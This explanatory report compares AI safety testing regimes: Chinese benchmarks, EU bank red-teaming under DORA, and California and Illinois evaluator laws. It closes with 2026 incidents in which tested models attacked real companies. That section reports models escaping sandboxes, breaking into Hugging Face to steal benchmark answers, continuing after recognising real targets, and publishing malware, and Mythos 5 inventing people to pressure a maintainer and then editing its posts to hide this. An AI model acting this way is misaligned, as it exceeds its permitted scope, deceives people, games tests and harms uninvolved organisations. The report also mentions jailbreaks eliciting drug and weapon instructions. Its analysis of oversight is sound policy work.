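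Chinese models do well in international rankings despite the rules, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (December 2025). Researchers outside China told the newspaper that Chinese chatbots were often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. The tests may partly explain this, but so may the filters on training data and users' messages, and nobody seems to have separated their effects.

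The results are worse under attack. China Media Project's *China’s Global AI Firewall* reports that simple, old jailbreaks got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making drugs and weapons. A few successful attacks do not show how often such attacks work, but both findings are what one would expect from developers who had practised mainly on direct questions.

In July 2026, an institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a new, tougher safety benchmark, Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The institute, which helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, found that current frameworks did not meet the need. The planned benchmark again covers 31 risks in five categories, but adds stress tests, jailbreak attacks and fuzzing, which feeds a system many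 automatically varied inputs.

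## Mandatory red-teaming of European banks

The EU requires its most important banks to undergo red-teaming. Its rules specify who takes part, how long the attack lasts and what happens afterwards, but leave the attack itself to the testers, which is almost the opposite of China's standard. The EU rules are based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which was adopted in December 2022 and has applied since 17 January 2025. Two of its articles require threat-led penetration tests, which are covert simulated attacks on a bank's live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers.

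An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in one system at a time. A threat-led test targets the whole bank, including its staff, who may receive a convincing email from a fake supplier or hold the door open for a stranger.

### From a voluntary scheme to a legal duty

Tests of this kind began in the Netherlands in 2016, before the law required them. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a voluntary common version for countries to adopt, called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) cites a concern that national schemes would be incompatible and make banks repeat work. By September 2024, 16 countries had adopted TIBER-EU and testers had carried out more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024).

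Lawmakers then made the existing method compulsory. DORA required regulators to draft the detailed rules "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework", which led to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). By the time the duty began, regulators had more than six years of experience with TIBER-EU. In contrast, the US executive order of 2023 created a reporting duty that was due to start months before NIST's testing guidelines were due.

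The duty applies to banks that regulators class as systemically important, and to the largest payment firms, exchanges and insurers. A regulator can excuse a firm whose risks do not justify such a test. Firms must normally run the test at least once every three years, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, which reproduces the law.

### One test, from the letter to the attestation

Suppose the ECB, which supervises the euro area's most significant banks, sends a letter requiring a red-team test to a bank that pays out half a country's salaries. The bank has three months to appoint someone to lead the test, draw up a plan and choose a code name. Within six months of the letter, it must also submit a scope document that lists all its critical functions and gives a reason for each one it wants to leave out. For each function in the test, the bank names the systems that support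 it and provisional "flags", the goals that the testers will try to reach. One flag might be gaining the ability to change the account number on an outgoing salary payment. The bank's board approves the document before the regulator does.

An outside threat intelligence firm now studies the bank as a criminal would, typically for about four weeks. It looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, careless posts by employees and data for sale on the dark web. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack and proposes scenarios, from which the bank's test leader picks at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. At most one may be based on an imagined future threat instead of current intelligence.

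The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which the bank and the regulator approve, and then attack for at least 12 weeks. They might send a payroll clerk a false invoice, take over her computer and work their way towards the payment system, reporting their progress every week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, so that they can still test the systems behind a strong outer defence. SecureBio had a similar advantage because it could switch off GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers.

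The tests run on systems that customers are using, so a mistake could crash the payment service or expose private data. The rules therefore forbid testers from deliberately interrupting critical functions, or from adding systems outside the agreed scope to the test without permission. The bank's test leader can suspend the attack. Afterwards, the testers must remove their backdoors and malware and securely delete information about the passwords they obtained.

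The bank tells its defenders, the "blue team", that the attack was a test only after it is over. The attackers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team then goes through the attack step by step and records what it noticed at the time, with log entries as evidence. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together. They also hold a "purple teaming" exercise, in which they examine the weaknesses and anything the testers had no chance to try.

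SecureBio keeps the answers to its private tests secret, but a bank's testers can explain everything because they built the attack for that bank and the next test will use new intelligence.

Once the regulator has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must identify the root cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible for it and the risk of not making it. OpenAI's system cards also list faults and fixes, but no rule requires OpenAI to name the person responsible for each fix.

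At the end, the regulator issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. Regulators in other EU countries can recognise this attestation. There is no pass mark, so a bank can receive an attestation even if the testers captured every flag. The regulator may refuse one if the bank's defenders learned of the test in advance, regardless of how many attacks they repelled.

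A bank that used all the time the rules allow would take about 60 weeks to do this, even with the shortest permitted attack and not counting the regulator's approval time.

### Who knows about the test

The bank may tell only those who need to know about the test: its board, the small control team that runs it, the testers, the intelligence firm and the regulator. The Commission reasons that security staff who expect an attack will be more alert than usual, so the test would overstate the strength of the bank's defences. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) tells everyone involved to refer to the bank by a code name that does not reveal its identity.

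Because the test is secret, an analyst who spots the intruders has every reason to think they are real and will raise the alarm. The control team therefore includes people senior enough to hear of the alarm and stop it from reaching the authorities. They must then propose a way to continue the test without revealing it, and the regulator must approve the proposal.

AI evaluators face the same difficulty with the model itself. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that it was being tested, and a bank whose staff did so as often would have trouble getting its attestation. The bank rules deal with the problem by requiring tests on live systems, whereas most AI testing takes place before release, in settings the tester has to invent.

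The Commission strongly encourages regulators to keep the officials who oversee a red-team test away from other supervisory work on the same bank until the test is over, partly so that the bank treats it as a chance to learn. But the bank's usual supervisors assess the results and the remediation plan afterwards, so a bank worried about their assessment still has a motive to propose an easy scope. The regulator's right to reject the scope document is the main protection against this.

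### What the rules demand of testers

Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27* reproduces the five criteria that testers must meet:

- They are of the highest suitability and reputability.
- They have the technical and organisational ability for the work, and specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming.
- An accreditation body in an EU country has certified them, or they follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.
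- They provide independent assurance, or an audit report, that they manage the risks of the test soundly.
- They have full professional indemnity insurance, which also covers misconduct and negligence.

"Highest reputability" is hard to check. Article 7 of the Delegated Regulation adds requirements that a bank can verify from a CV:

| | Threat intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
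| Manager | At least 5 years' experience | At least 5 years' experience |
| Other staff | At least one person with 2 years | At least two people with 2 years each |
| References from earlier assignments | 3 | 5 |
| Earlier assignments by the team, combined | 3 | 5 |

The testers' skills must include writing exploits, manipulating people, getting into buildings and understanding the bank's business. The EU's code for AI accepts a doctorate as one way to qualify, but the rules for bank testing do not accept one in place of the required five years of experience.

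These numbers are less demanding than they look. The references must come from work "related to penetration testing and red team testing", which seems to include ordinary penetration tests, although the Commission warns in its recitals that skill in those is not enough. A firm could probably meet the requirement without ever having run a threat-led test, leaving the bank and the regulator to judge whether it was able to run one.

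The rules on independence depend on the role. The intelligence provider must come from outside the bank. The same company may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but it must keep the two teams apart, and the intelligence staff may not help to defend the bank at the same time. Significant banks must also use external testers. Other firms, such as insurers, may use their own staff as testers if the regulator agrees and has checked for conflicts of interest. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past year.

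A firm that uses internal testers must bring in external ones for every third test. If it is tested every three years, external testers might attack it only once in nine years. A mixed team counts as internal, so adding one external consultant does not meet this requirement.

The bank chooses and pays its testers, much as OpenAI chose the evaluators for Astra. But the bank must first send the regulator evidence of the testers' qualifications, and may not sign the contract if the regulator objects. The testers are in effect licensed for a single job, whereas California designates AI auditors in advance. They still have a commercial reason to keep the bank happy, but the regulator receives their weekly updates and final report, which makes it harder for them to go easy on the bank without being noticed.

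In exceptional circumstances, a bank that cannot find a qualified provider may hire one that does not meet the requirements in Article 7, provided that it takes measures against the added risk and records them. According to the recitals, the bank has to show that no qualified provider was available. The regulator can still block the contract. The exception does not cover DORA's own five criteria, so the bank could perhaps accept testers with only four references, but not testers without insurance.

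The attestation is meant to record whether the bank used this exception. The annex that requires this cites "Article 5(3)", which does not exist in the final regulation and looks like a leftover from a draft.

The EU's AI code is more lenient about the same problem. An AI developer that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator may rely on its own tests alone, while a significant bank must still hire an outside tester, even a less experienced one. The bank rule is better because a shortage of experts lowers the quality of the outside test but does not eliminate it.

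### Fixed process, open technique

The ECB describes DORA and the Delegated Regulation as the "what" of a test and TIBER-EU as the "how". The law fixes the roles, the order of the phases, the minimum length of the attack, the qualifications and the contents of each report, but not the techniques that testers must try. Each bank's test plan lists the techniques they may and may not use, with ethical limits on deceiving staff, and the bank and the regulator can approve changes during the attack. Testers who wrote their fraudulent emails by hand in 2018 could have a language model write them in 2026 without any change in the rules.

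The European rule is mostly management-based, with some prescriptive numbers. These numbers concern people and time, whereas the fixed numbers in China's standard concern test questions. A requirement for five years' experience will probably mean much the same in 2030, however attacks change.

The documents also differ in how easily officials can change them. Amending DORA takes new legislation, but the Commission can revise the Delegated Regulation. TIBER-EU ranks below both, and the central banks update it themselves, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) records. DNB, the Dutch central bank, periodically revises lower-level templates such as its *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report format* (2026).

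One drawback of a fixed process is that the active phase must run for at least twelve weeks, even if the testers capture every flag in the second. They can use the remaining time to try other routes, but a small exchange may question whether the extra weeks are worth the money.

### Results, costs and the supply of testers

There is little public evidence on results. In its 2024 paper, the ECB credited the tests with concrete improvements in banks' resilience and reported no noteworthy incidents. But it was recommending its own framework, and it gave no figures on how often testers reached their flags or how many weaknesses the banks repaired. The safety record is encouraging for attacks on live systems, but by the rule of three, 100 tests without a serious incident are compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 3%.

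The mandatory tests are too recent to judge. *Digital operational resilience testing*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, gives firms until January 2028 to complete the first round. Even then, outsiders may learn little, because the results go to the bank and its regulators, and testers need permission to disclose them.

Supervisors have other evidence that banks need the tests. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The review was part of general supervision, so it cannot show whether threat-led tests work. Comparing banks that had already taken a test with banks that had not would be more useful.

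The FMA calls the tests "very resource-intensive" but does not say what they cost. Austrian officials try not to schedule them at the same time as the regulator's own IT audits of the same firm. The Commission evidently thought a shortage of testers was possible, since it wrote the exception, but it expected the problem to be rare. Regulators may be short of skilled people too. The ECB acknowledged that guiding such a test requires skills supervisors don't usually have. Each test needs an official to manage it and at least one deputy.

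### How far the comparison with AI holds

A bank can list its critical functions and the systems behind them. It will argue with the regulator about what to include, but both sides know what a payment system is and can tell whether the testers have gained the power to redirect salaries. A foundation model has no such list, because its users keep finding new things to do with it. Many of the flags would also be open to dispute, because experts can disagree about whether an answer gives meaningful help to someone making a pathogen, and disagree even more about what counts as harmful manipulation of voters.

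The attackers are also better known, because criminals have robbed banks through their computers for decades and an intelligence firm can study what they did. But this advantage is shrinking. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reports that the ECB told banks in 2026 to strengthen their defences against AI-led attacks, whether or not the banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The rules allow one forward-looking scenario per test, which may soon be too few.

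The banks' timetable would not work for foundation models. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, which is longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that followed the bank rules exactly would still be testing one flagship when the next was ready, and a test every three years would miss most models. A developer's monitoring staff, who are the closest thing it has to a blue team, change more slowly than its models. A covert test of whether they notice a customer assembling a cyberattack would be quite similar to a bank test.

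The outside intelligence provider is probably the part of the bank rules most worth copying. The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra has already shown the value of a scenario that the developer did not write. The bank rules require this kind of second view without making the scenarios public, so secrecy is a weak reason for letting the developer choose the threats. An outside author would have less evidence to work from in AI than in banking, since no case files exist for most of the disasters that worry governments. It might only replace OpenAI's guesses with other guesses, but they would not all come from the company selling the model.

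## Laws that regulate the evaluator: California, Illinois, Massachusetts and Australia

California plans to vet AI evaluators before any developer has to hire one, whereas European regulators vet a bank's testers one contract at a time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to do this on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate some AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), a status that recognises their expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

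California turned to regulating evaluators after several attempts to require audits of developers had failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists four bills from 2025 that lost an audit requirement in the legislature. One was SB 53, now the state's disclosure law for the most advanced models. An early version would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. Industry groups had objected that AI auditing barely existed as a profession. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards, and with what guarantees of independence.

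### What SB 813 asks of an IVO

The text of the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO and for losing that status. The agency chooses the criteria, but it must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
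- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses, with no "operational or management dependence" on it and no interference in its conclusions.

An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. For example, it could accept a flat fee of $400,000, but not $300,000 plus a $100,000 bonus for a favourable report. The rule does not remove the pressure to please the company in order to be hired again the next year, which is probably more common.

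California's wording on independence is close to that of the EU's code of practice, but the EU code also rules out financial dependence, which California treats as a conflict for the IVO to manage. An evaluator that earned 80% of its income from one laboratory would struggle to meet the EU definition, but might meet California's if it could show that the income did not affect its judgement. The agency could still write a stricter rule.

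When deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity was not on the list in the July version, but it belongs there because a criminal could use an evaluator's access and notes.

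To revoke an IVO's designation for missing a dangerous fault, the agency would have to treat the miss as a sign of incompetence, because a miss is not by itself a ground for revocation. Even a good test can miss a rare failure, so the agency would need to examine how the IVO had tested.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes changes in its governance and funding. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. The report need not contain any findings about a model, so Californians may not learn from it whether a particular chatbot passed.

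The law does not mention red-teaming. Applicants must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use, so one IVO could rely on skilled attackers and another on a fixed set of questions.

The definitions are also unclear. An IVO is a kind of AI auditor, which means someone who conducts "covered" audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SecureBio, which tests what models can do, would not obviously fit. But another clause lets an IVO register without auditing legal compliance, which suggests that legislators wanted to admit organisations like SecureBio. The criteria also refer to a model "in operation", although red-teamers do much of their most useful work before release. The agency could clear up both points in its rules, and it should, because otherwise the designation might go mainly to firms that are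 good at reviewing documents rather than testing models.

The agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology, state law, industry standards and best practices change. An earlier version of the bill called for a review at least once a year. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to drop the interval so that the reviewers would not be reviewing constantly. His reason is understandable, but the change leaves no date by which an outdated criterion must be removed.

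### Why a developer might hire one

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

The 2025 version of the bill offered developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification by a state-approved private body. If a certified model had helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital had sued, the court would have presumed that the developer was not liable, and the hospital would have had to rebut that presumption. Under the final law, the developer can show that it underwent an audit to a recognised standard, and the court weighs this with the rest of the evidence.

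The change was wise, because a certificate that shields a company from lawsuits is worth a lot of money, and companies would have looked for the most lenient issuer. But the final law gives developers much less reason to hire an IVO. Some may still do so to reassure large customers or to prepare for a law that makes it compulsory.

### The registry

AB 1405 works more like a licence to practise. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open an auditor registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered audits. Each auditor receives a number and must display it in advertising, and anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. After an audit, the auditor must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the work followed the law. The agency can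 investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General.

Registration under AB 1405 will reveal little about an auditor's skill. Auditors must supply specified information about themselves, but the digest mentions no exam or minimum experience, whereas the manager of a European bank's red team needs five years of experience. SB 813 is supposed to identify the experts, while AB 1405 mainly ensures that the state knows which auditors are in business and can act against dishonest ones.

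The bill's rules on auditors changing jobs became weaker as it moved forward. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from joining a company within a year of auditing it and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous year. Under the final law, auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company during the audit. The digest lists no waiting period afterwards, so an auditor could apparently seek a job there as soon as the audit ends. A general ban on audits by people with compromising financial, business or employment ties should still exclude some former employees.

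Legislators may have thought that a strict gap would leave too few people in an already small profession. Many of the people who can test an advanced model have worked for a company that builds one, or would like to. A six-month gap might have been a reasonable compromise.

Accountants and accounting firms can be exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them. This makes sense for covered audits because accountants are used to checking internal controls. It would make much less sense for red-teaming. But a red team that attacks a model to see what it can do is not checking legal compliance, so if AB 1405 defines a covered audit as SB 813 does, most of the outside testing of GPT-6 Astra would not have required registration.

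The scheme could be expensive to run for its size. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) includes the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university group probably could not. However, the estimate assumed some money from the state's general fund, and the final law's costs may differ.

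### The November recommendations

Later in September, Governor Newsom of California issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents working to defeat AI companies' security protocols. He told state agencies to speed up work on both new laws and convened four outside experts to recommend further laws. One of the experts, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had co-written *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to use them.

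The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its proposals would make the voluntary system compulsory, according to the accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power is for when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

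Testing during training and development would be a large change, because most of the outside evaluators of GPT-6 Astra and its successor received a nearly finished model shortly before release. By then a company may already have used the model internally for months. An evaluator present from the start could see what the company tried, what went wrong and what it decided to ignore.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, understands the report to call for mandatory "embedded evaluators", who would presumably work inside the companies. They would have far better information than a tester who gets three days, but they might come to share the assumptions of the people they evaluate. A state that used them would be wise to rotate them and to keep some testers outside the companies.

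The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects supporters' reactions, which reveal more of the report's contents. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of advanced AI, welcomed a proposal to count a company as a large developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. A law that applied only above a certain revenue would miss a start-up that raised $2 billion and trained a dangerous model but sold nothing. AVERI also agreed with the report that IVOs should first monitor steps towards AI that improves itself.

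Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was encouraged that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays the evaluators and who selects them. Leaving this open is also a large omission, because an evaluator's independence depends heavily on both decisions, and companies will lobby hard over them.

Other supporters include Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect. Becerra promised to move quickly with the legislature, starting in January, on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. His support matters most, since Newsom is leaving office and the recommendations have no legal force until legislators act.

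The list from the governor's office does not show how much opposition the plan will face, because a governor's office does not collect criticism of its own proposals. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed a voluntary version of SB 813, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended. Both groups have more reason to oppose a compulsory system.

Timing is another difficulty. If legislators required testing from 2027, the rules for designating IVOs might not be ready until 2028. The state would have to finish the rules early, as Newsom has asked, or accept evaluators it had not yet vetted.

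### Checking the promises or testing the model

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups SB 315 with laws in California and New York that also rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

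If a developer of large foundation models has more than $500 million in annual revenue, SB 315 requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. An outside auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit's methods and conflicts of interest. It must also name everyone involved and be signed by the lead auditor.

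State officials can see the full report, but the public gets a high-level summary that the developer publishes on its own website. The developer will be tempted to make this summary flattering. The Attorney General can compare it with the full report, which should prevent lies but may not prevent careful omissions.

A Massachusetts Senate provision would instead require independent evaluators to test the models. To see the difference, suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to release no model until a safety committee approves it.

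| What goes wrong | Compliance audit, as in Illinois | Independent test of the model, as in the Massachusetts provision |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skip the promised test to meet a launch date | Likely to find it in the records | Would not show that they skipped it, but might find the danger they missed |
| The committee approves the release after the launch | Likely to find it | Would miss it |
| The developer runs the test, but with weak prompts that make the model look harmless | May miss it, because the developer did what it promised | Could find it, if the evaluator is better at elicitation |
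| The model helps with weapons whenever someone switches off its classifiers | Finds it only if the developer already has it on file | Could find it, if the evaluator can switch them off |
| Staff mark a fault as repaired without changing anything | Likely to find it | Could find it by trying the same attack |

A test is better than an audit at finding dangers that the developer does not know about, such as the DNA-screening fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. Before SecureBio's test, an auditor could have read every file at OpenAI and found no record of the fault.

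The Illinois audit's timing is also a weakness. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its more capable successor eleven weeks apart, so an annual auditor could review both after they were released. That review may improve the company's later conduct, but it could not prevent a bad release. A duty to test helps more if it applies before each major release.

Legislators can describe a compliance audit more easily than an independent test of a model. Auditors have long checked companies against their written policies, and their findings are fairly easy to verify. A duty to have an independent evaluator test a model means little until the law specifies the evaluator's access, time and scope.

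OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, perhaps because they already keep most of the records it demands. Anthropic has since proposed a stronger approach in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were justified. Reading the files and testing the models together is better than doing either alone, because an evaluator who doubted a claim in the files could test it on the model.

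LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Australia also has a proposal for legislation on independent evaluation, a term that could mean reading a company's documents, attacking its model, or both.

### The trade associations' objections

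The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405 in 2025 because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. It recommended impact assessments as more workable. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups made much the same complaint and argued that auditors should be certified and face legal consequences for misconduct.

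The associations' objection was largely fair as a description of the field, and the problem will affect Illinois, where SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". There may not be many for AI safety. But the objection is a weak reason to oppose a registry with conduct rules and penalties, which supplies some of what the associations said was missing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes two supporters who made this point. TechEquity Action expected the California bill to help create a qualified profession, and Oakland Privacy thought a registry would help companies find auditors.

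I suspect the associations feared that the state would next require companies to use approved auditors, which is easier once it has a list of them. The November recommendations suggest that they were right to expect this. The associations preferred impact assessments, but an assessment conducted by the company is a poor substitute for an outside evaluator, whose purpose is to notice what the company overlooked or would rather not report.

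TechNet's coalition also objected to protecting auditors' employees who report misconduct, because federal and state law already protect whistleblowers and a second set of rules might confuse them. The final law kept the protection. Some duplication seems worth accepting, since an auditor's junior staff may be the only people who know that a favourable report left something out.

The Chamber's criticism of SB 813 had more effect. As it stood in July 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, replied that a standing body could keep standards current, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete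 before they took effect.

Both had a point, and the legislature dropped the commission. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, accepted the final one by 37 to 0. The final law, SB 813, gives the work to an existing agency, advised by working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It decides who counts as an expert but lets the experts choose their methods. The agency only has to identify and consider existing standards, so no public body in California now has a duty under SB 813 to write a standard for testing models.

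TechNet also warned of a patchwork of state rules, pointing to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. A developer selling the same model in every state might face incompatible standards of good practice. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept work that a company has already commissioned for a similar requirement elsewhere. The draft Great American AI Act would create a federal licence for IVOs, which could resolve the remaining conflicts.

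Until Congress legislates, other states may copy California. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance across the country and abroad. If so, the agency's criteria for IVOs could become a common standard and reduce the patchwork of state rules. That makes it more important for the criteria to cover testing a model as well as auditing a company's files.

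## Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies in 2026

Under SB 813, California will judge evaluators mainly on their expertise and independence. Events in 2026 also raised the question of whether an evaluator can keep the model it is testing away from people outside the test. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and a model in a UK government test tried to deceive real programmers.

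Most of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. The testers had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full ability.

### What the models reached

OpenAI disclosed its case first, on 21 July. Its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release.

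The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

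All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, they did.

| Model | What it did | Effect | Response to signs of a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
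| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library for about an hour | 15 systems ran it, and the model used one security company's credentials to get further into its systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
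| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three companies in the first group of incidents on 27 July. It could reach only two of the companies at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic did not mention the deleted records in its July report but included them in its longer assessment in September.

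*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and internet access was again open by mistake. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the models stopped once they identified the companies as real, and reportedly took no information. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Meta had confirmed a similar breach in August.

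The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on in its tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In ten of these runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

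This behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour.

### Open doors, impossible tasks and the models' conduct

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. Accounts differ on why they were not. Irregular told the *Wall Street Journal* that Google's model was not supposed to get online. But a source told Axios that Irregular and the AI companies had never fully agreed on procedures for evaluations that typically had internet access. Anthropic describes both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". If the source is right, a technician checking the settings might not have seen anything wrong, because Irregular and the companies had different ideas of what the settings should be.

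Faulty tasks made the problem worse. Two of Anthropic's models began looking elsewhere when they had trouble reaching the fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. This only partly explains the behaviour, since AISI also saw it in runs with correct instructions.

AISI deliberately left internet access on because its staff wanted models to have the tools that a human attacker would have. They had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and acknowledge that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI's environment was meant to be sealed, but the models found a way out, so correct settings would not have been enough to contain them.

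The models' conduct is the most disputed cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. In September it withdrew that assessment and said it regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and that they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had also found some hope in the research model's decision to stop, but when its researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

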